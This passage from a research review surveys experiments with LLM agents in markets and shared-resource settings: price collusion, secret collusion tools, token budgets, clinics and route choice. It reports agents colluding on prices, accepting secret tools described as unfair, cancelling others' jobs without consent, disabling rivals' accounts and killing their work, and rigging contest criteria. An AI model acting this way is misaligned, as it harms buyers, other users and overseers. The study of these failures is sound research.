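| 5 | Not within 1,000 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% | $2.10 |

Keppo and colleagues report excesses of 36% for three sellers, 11% for four and 3% for five, and conclude that collusion breaks down as more sellers join. With the adjusted benchmark, the decline is much less complete. Three sellers charged the full monopoly price, and four charged about the same percentage above the competitive price as two did. Even the figure for five sellers is a low estimate, because it averages the lowest price in the final round of each run.

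The number of rounds until prices settled does not by itself measure collusion. Two sellers told to care only about immediate profit settled at the competitive price after 159 rounds. Four sellers took longer to align their prices (542 rounds), and five sellers may have charged high prices without ever aligning them.

These results do not show whether the agents would have punished a rival for undercutting them, which is the usual test of strategy in experiments with Q-learning agents. Keppo and colleagues looked for prices that were both high and aligned. The sellers often wrote about avoiding price wars in their reasoning, which fits a collusive strategy, but the bidding plans collected by Zhu and colleagues show that such text can match behaviour only loosely.

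Differences between two sellers usually lowered prices. The excess fell from 22% to 10% when one seller was short-sighted, and to 7% when one could not see its rival's past prices. It was 2% against a Q-learning agent that had stopped learning and 8% against one that was still learning. But pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter version left the excess at 21%. The smaller model learned to follow the larger one's prices, although this took 458 rounds.

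A junction operator could apply the result about past prices by hiding each fleet's bids from its rivals. That might make bidding less competitive if other bidders use simple learning programs, since Banchio and Skrzypacz found that Q-learning agents bid more competitively when they could see the lowest bid that would have won.

### Changing the model or the instructions

Keppo and colleagues repeated their two-seller tests with GPT-5-mini, five times per condition. The main pattern held, with high prices between two patient sellers and lower prices when the sellers differed, but the amounts changed greatly.

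Two patient GPT-5-mini sellers charged $2.31, which is 57% above the competitive price and well above even the monopoly price of $1.92. By the paper's demand formula, that would earn their owners only about 7% more than the competitive price would. The DeepSeek sellers charged $1.80, which harmed buyers less and would earn their owners about 47% more than the competitive price.

Short-sighted GPT-5-mini sellers instead priced too low. They charged about $1.05, although the competitive price for sellers who care only about immediate profit was $1.47. At $1.05, each would earn about a tenth of the competitive profit.

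Differences between sellers also protected buyers less with GPT-5-mini than with DeepSeek. When one seller was short-sighted, the price was still 36% above the competitive level with GPT-5-mini, compared with 10% with DeepSeek. When one seller could not see its rival's prices, the figures were 42% and 7%. A regulator who relied on the DeepSeek results would therefore have underestimated the GPT-5-mini prices.

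An instruction to avoid collusion had the largest effect. It lowered the price charged by two patient GPT-5-mini sellers from $2.31 to $1.04, close to their cost. Earlier research had found that rewording the prompt changed prices but did not make them competitive, so an explicit ban seems to work differently from rewording. But the ban also eliminated nearly all of the sellers' profit, which gives owners a strong reason to leave it out. Keppo and colleagues doubt that regulators could check whether it had been included.

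### Accepting a secret channel

Agents could also collude when someone offers them the means. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents in four-player games a secret tool to share with one partner, either a private message channel or strategic hints. They told each agent that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players, and the agent was free to decline. They made each offer 500 times to each of four small models and 100 times to each of eight others.

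Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. When the researchers removed the language about unfairness, Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90%, while Claude accepted the channel 100% of the time and the hints 49%. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused the tools when they were described as unfair but accepted them when the wording was neutral.

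Two taxis from the same company have good reason to share information, so accepting a private channel is not wrong in itself. Not every refusal reflects a judgement about fairness, since Claude also refused tools that were available to all players on equal terms. Qwen accepted those tools every time.

The agent's goal affected some models' choices. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints 14% of the time, down from 100%, but still always accepted the channel. Apart from DeepSeek-R1, the eight open-weight models did not change their answers.

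A partner's refusal could also block a deal. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose Claude as their partner for the hints at least 95% of the time, and Claude always declined, so at most 5% of their offers led to a working alliance. Agents that learned from these refusals would presumably choose another partner.

The researchers let only four small models go on to play with the tools. The partners coordinated against the other players and opened lasting gaps in their scores. The games had no prices or bids, so they do not show how much a secret channel would be worth at a junction. An operator could still test bidding agents with similar offers before admitting them. The offers should use neutral wording, because a company selling such a channel to taxi fleets would probably describe it as a coordination service.

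## Experiments with AI agents serving different users

Bidding agents affect one another through prices, but many agents that serve different users share resources that nobody sells, such as a research group's computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a free road. Experiments with such agents show which failures arise without a market and which of those failures a payment rule might prevent.

### One agent for everyone or one each

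*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two ways to serve a group of users. In one, a single coordinator receives everyone's requests. In the other, each user has a separate agent, and the agents can message each other. The paper tested five models in 77 scenarios across four kinds of task.

In the first task, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text that a language model produces. In one scenario, Nadia needs 40 test runs for a launch decision on Monday, Viktor wants ten runs for a paper, Omar has 40 routine checks, and Rosa has a build that can wait until Friday. Together they need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million, enough for all of Nadia's runs and five of Viktor's.

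Every job starts automatically. By the scenario's figures, if nobody intervenes, the budget runs out when the jobs are about a third done, and none finishes. Somebody has to cancel some jobs early so that others can finish, and the system lets any agent cancel any job.

The table shows results for two models on three of the tasks. In the merge queue, software fixes wait to be tested before a release deadline. For the token budget and the merge queue, the figures are the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible value. For the clinic, which is fully booked, they are the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without a routine patient losing theirs altogether.

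| Task | Opus 5, one coordinator | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one coordinator | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merge queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

The agents sharing the token budget did even worse when they could not send messages, reaching 7% of the optimum with Claude Opus 5 and 2% with Claude Sonnet 5.

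### Leaving the problem to others

As teams sharing the token budget grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol and from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5. Scores were lower when fewer agents participated and when agents spent tokens on jobs that never finished.

Selfishness does not explain this, because an agent that cared only about Nadia's runs could have cancelled everyone else's jobs and finished all 40 of hers. The system recorded who cancelled what, which may have deterred some agents, but doing nothing did not help Nadia either.

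Some agents acted selfishly, or nearly so. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run on average. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, presumably because an agent had finally made cuts, but a higher score would be little help to a user whose jobs had been cancelled.

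Paliskara and colleagues then added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. Every version of the lead raised the score, by between 13 and 57 percentage points. In groups of four and eight users, a lead told to rank jobs by value even scored higher than the coordinator. That comparison favours the lead, because the researchers told it to spend tokens where they would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, but told the coordinator only "Do your best for everyone."

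In the merge queue, agents mainly needed information on which fixes mattered most. Teams that had a lead and the release manager's order of priority reached 97% of the best possible value, and Opus 5 agents that had the order did about as well without a lead.

The clinic's agents often failed to act on facts they already had. In some scenarios, information about a patient arrived over several calls. When Opus 5 teams failed to book an urgent patient in these scenarios, the responsible agent had every relevant fact by its last action in 57% of cases. It often offered a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

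The researchers told the agents to insist on a same-day visit, to use information from other callers such as relatives, and to book before ending the call. The success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5, although what the patients wanted had not changed.

Agents also neglect shared problems when they all have the same goal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked for a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both. A single agent had to choose between the two targets, as did a team of one manager and eight programmers all running the same model.

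With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less with two less capable models. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program and more likely to ignore or explain away problems outside their own part.

The agents did reliably better when one programmer was responsible for the safety of the whole program and the manager wrote down the safety requirements, but not when they reviewed each other's work. A team lead may therefore be useful even where no interests conflict.

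### Messages that arrive too late

In Paliskara and colleagues' fourth task, personal assistants place a joint food order or make a group booking. One user has a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured this request about twice as often as the team did.

The teams' main problem was timing. In at least 94% of completed runs, the agent that placed the order was sent the request at some point or already had it from its own user. But it had the request when it placed the order in only 47% to 67% of runs, depending on the model. When it did, it got the order right 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% otherwise.

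The researchers reran failed cases with a lock that stopped an agent from checking out until it had read its messages. The request survived in 73% of reruns with Opus 5 and 62% with Sonnet 5, compared with 46% and 30% without the lock. Putting one agent in charge of checkout, which resembles the remedy for the token budget, worked no better than rerunning the cases unchanged.

In 58% of Opus 5 team runs and 53% of Sonnet 5 team runs, at least one agent also made a claim about a person that its information did not support. Opus 5 identified these claims, including those in its own teams' runs, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human ones. They also did not establish that the claims caused the worse results. The published counts do not show whether the claims helped the agents' own users, so they cannot be used to tell manipulation from error.

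Discussion does not always bring out the facts either. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew something the others did not. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly.

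### Fifty drivers with the same idea

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 agents chose between two identical roads each simulated day. A trip on a road used by n agents takes 20 + 80 × n/50 minutes, so with 25 agents on each road, everyone takes 60 minutes. This even split is an equilibrium because an agent that switched alone would take 61.6 minutes.

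The agents were copies of GPT-5.4 mini without extended reasoning. Each saw its own recent travel times and, in most versions of the experiment, a daily message to all drivers. With no message, nearly all the agents switched roads together every day, and trips averaged 96 minutes. A report of the previous day's times cut the average to 71 minutes, and a tip naming the less crowded road cut it to 64.

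The researchers then added one sentence to the tip, warning that many drivers were expected to see it and switch. The average rose to 95 minutes because about 96% of the agents stayed on one of the two roads.

This outcome is far from an equilibrium. With 47 agents on the crowded road, each takes 95.2 minutes. An agent that switched alone would be the fourth on the quiet road and take 26.4 minutes, saving 69 minutes. It would also make the trip slightly faster for the 46 agents it left behind, so a conflict of interest cannot explain why it stays. Each agent apparently expected the others to switch, and because they all reasoned alike, hardly any did. The few that tried the quiet road usually went back the next day. The researchers continued all ten runs to day 100, and the crowding persisted in every one.

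Other models avoided the trap, at least partly:

- **Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash** also became warier of the tip, but they never settled on one road. The warning added about 3 minutes to the average trip for Claude and 5 for Gemini.
- **GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning switched on** averaged 70 minutes at low effort and 75 at medium effort, and it never got stuck.
- **GPT-6 Luna**, a newer model, escaped without reasoning. At its default reasoning setting it got stuck even when the message contained only the tip, and trips averaged 92 minutes.

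More reasoning therefore helped one model but hurt another. All the prompts also included an instruction to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged agents to second-guess the tip.

Trips were shorter when agents got different messages than when they all got the same one. In groups of 20 agents that saw the previous day's times, trips averaged 71 minutes. The average fell to 65 minutes when five of the agents got the tip and warning instead, but rose to 95 when all 20 did.

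Real agents may differ more than these copies did, because their owners give them different instructions. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), people wrote instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf. The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves, and depended heavily on who had written the instructions. This makes identical behaviour somewhat less of a concern, although agents left on their default settings would still be nearly identical. It also means that people who are bad at instructing an agent may get worse deals.

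### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also ran the game with 240 people in groups of 20. Trips averaged about 62 minutes, whether people saw the previous day's times or the tip with the warning. Some people usually took the recommended road and others usually avoided it, so traffic stayed nearly balanced between the two roads.

Another 240 people then shared the roads with GPT-5.4 mini agents. Everyone saw the tip and the warning. The table gives average travel times in minutes and includes the all-human and all-agent groups for comparison.

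| Agents in a group of 20 | Whole group | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | 62 | – |
| 5 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 10 | 62 | 57 | 67 |
| 15 | 71 | 44 | 80 |
| 20 | 96 | – | 96 |

With 15 agents in the group, people took the recommended road 91% of the time, which left them little room to help more. If all 15 agents use one road and all five people use the other, each agent's trip takes 80 minutes and each person's takes 40, for an average of 70.

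People seem to have learned this from their own travel times, since they had little idea how many of the players were AI. Their average guess was between 63% and 69%, whether the true share was 25%, 50% or 75%.

In the route-choice models described earlier, self-driving cars mostly gained a little and left human drivers worse off. Here the people gained from the agents' mistake, and the agents' owners would have lost time. The average for 10 agents and 10 people was 62 minutes, the same as for people alone, so a city that looked only at that average would miss a difference of more than nine minutes between the two groups.

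### A server that nobody tries, then everybody uses

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), by the same researchers, reports a related problem with computing capacity. Each agent must finish one job before a deadline and can send it to server A or server B. Server A breaks down and recovers, but the status report is two rounds old and still lists it as unavailable.

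In one test, the agents had used only B so far, and their instructions did not at first mention that A might recover. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A in none of their 1,152 decisions. Another version added 69 words explaining that A could recover once and would then stay up. With these words and a detailed status report, Luna chose A in 58% of its decisions and Haiku in 99%. With a compact report, they hardly ever chose A.

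Agents running on most models crowded onto server A once they knew it was working. In the final round of another test, nine jobs remained. Server A could complete six and B could complete two, so at most eight could finish. All the agents saw a record showing that A had just completed a job. Four of the five models tested sent nearly every job to A, which completed six while B went unused. An agent that chose A had a six-in-nine chance of success, but would have been certain to succeed at B. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured B and completed 4.88 jobs on average.

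Agents with identical prompts can do better than this by choosing at random. If each picked A about 74% of the time, 7.40 jobs would finish on average. None of the five models reached that average.

The researchers next gave each agent a number without saying what it was for. When the nine agents had different numbers, GPT-6.1 Sol's average rose from 6.00 jobs to 7.25 and Gemini's from 5.04 to 7.25. When all nine had the same number, the averages were 5.12 and 5.50. Luna and Haiku hardly responded to the numbers. Telling these two models that nine agents were competing did not solve the problem either.

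Some models did well with an explicit rule that agents with numbers below 0.22 had to use B and the rest had to use A. Sol and Haiku followed it exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. A weaker version let the agents with higher numbers choose freely. It lowered Luna's average from 6.25 to 5.25 because too many of those agents also chose B.

### When the users' aims cannot all be met

Anthropic tested a sharper conflict, in which three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. They soon assumed that someone was obstructing them and began disabling each other's accounts and running scripts that shut down each other's work.

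The outcome depended on the model. Mythos 5 agents agreed to a truce in 98% of 120 runs, although some first locked the others out. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to decide which programming language performed best. The agent assigned to Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It was serving its user by manipulating the choice of rules, before there was any report to falsify. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their own users' requests.

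In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that sent requests 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Sending more requests may well have helped an agent as long as the others held back, but all the agents did it.

### When delegation helps

Agents can also find agreements that people miss. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player privately valued the colours differently, so a trade could benefit both sides. Every player played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model. An Advisor suggested moves, a Coach commented on the player's own plans, and a Delegate made moves for the player. Players could refuse the help at any turn.

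Groups with access to the Delegate achieved about 62% of the largest possible gain, compared with 54% for groups without AI in an earlier experiment. The Advisor and the Coach made little difference. Even players who never let the Delegate make an offer for them gained 22% more than players in the earlier experiment. Neither of the Delegate's advantages was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so both may be due to chance.

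The gain probably came from the Delegate proposing larger and less even trades that still benefited both sides, whereas people tend to prefer one-for-one swaps. When the Advisor recommended an offer, players sent it unchanged only 71% of the time. They still liked the Advisor best, with 44% choosing it for a future game and 19% choosing the Delegate.

People who delegate may also get worse treatment from other people. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people divided points in groups of three, where any two could make a deal. People made all the decisions, but the screen labelled some of them as AI. In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less. The loss was nearly as large when the instructions said the AI was acting for a human. A principal could therefore gain from her agent's better offers but lose because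 others offer it less.

### Which failures a payment rule could address

The table sorts the failures by their main cause, though some have more than one cause. The flooded queue, for example, came from both competing aims and identical behaviour.

| Failure | Main cause | Could a payment rule help? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cancel other users' jobs or lock each other out | Conflict of interest | Yes, if the system also prevents the use of force |
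| Agents flood a queue with requests | Conflict of interest | Yes, with a charge for each request |
| An assistant orders before it reads a request | Missing information | Very little |
| No agent tries the recovered server | Missing information | Very little |
| Agents crowd one road or one server | Identical responses | Only if a manager also assigns places |
| Agents let the token budget run out | Inaction | Only if every agent has to bid |
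| Clinic agents fail to book patients they know are urgent | Inaction | Very little |

The best evidence that payments can resolve conflicts of interest comes from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models in four games where each player does better by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. In one game, two players each get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both refuse. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 3.

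Suppose both players sign a contract under which anyone who refuses to cooperate gives 2 points to a partner who cooperates. Whatever the partner does, cooperating then earns 2 points and refusing earns 1. When agents could propose such contracts and vote on them, the average gain across the four games rose from 7% to 80% of the gain from full cooperation. It rose to 70% when agents could instead hand their decisions to a mediator with a published plan, a little like the coordinator in *Worse Together*.

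These contracts were binding, but in the fight over the program's language, an agent that lost an auction could still have locked the winner out. The token budget has the same weakness, because any agent can cancel a job that another has paid for.

Charging for each request would work better for the flooded queue. At one cent a request, the 2.4 million requests would have cost the agents' owners about $24,000, and an agent that took its owner's spending into account would have sent far fewer.

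Payments help much less when agents all respond in the same way. On the two roads, a toll could charge each driver for the delay that driver causes others. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, the toll would double the gain from switching roads, from 69 minutes to the equivalent of about 138. But the agents had already passed up a 69-minute saving day after day. Agents might respond more to a posted price than to a travel time, though nobody has tested this.

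A manager could instead sell or give away 25 places on each road, or six on server A and two on server B. This limit would spread the agents out equally well whether places were auctioned or given out first come, first served. Prices would matter only for deciding who gets a place when there are too few places, as with the ninth job.

Payments may not even help agents settle on a plan that suits them all. Tewolde and colleagues included a game in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together and neither gains by abandoning the other. Contracts were the only arrangement tested under which GPT-4o and a small Qwen model still failed at this game. The researchers suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models.

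Inaction would defeat an auction in a different way, because inactive agents wouldn't bid. The operator could submit a default bid from each user's settings, much as a wallet agent does for a passenger. That would have cut some jobs from the token budget without any agent having to take charge.

An auction would also discourage users from exaggerating the urgency of their jobs. The token experiment left out this problem because its simulated researchers described their jobs honestly, and Rosa even volunteered that hers could wait until Friday. If a coordinator relies on such descriptions, every user has a reason to call each job urgent, and the coordinator then cannot tell Nadia's launch tests from Omar's routine checks. Under VCG payments, Rosa would have to pay for the work her build displaced, so she would do best to admit that it could wait.
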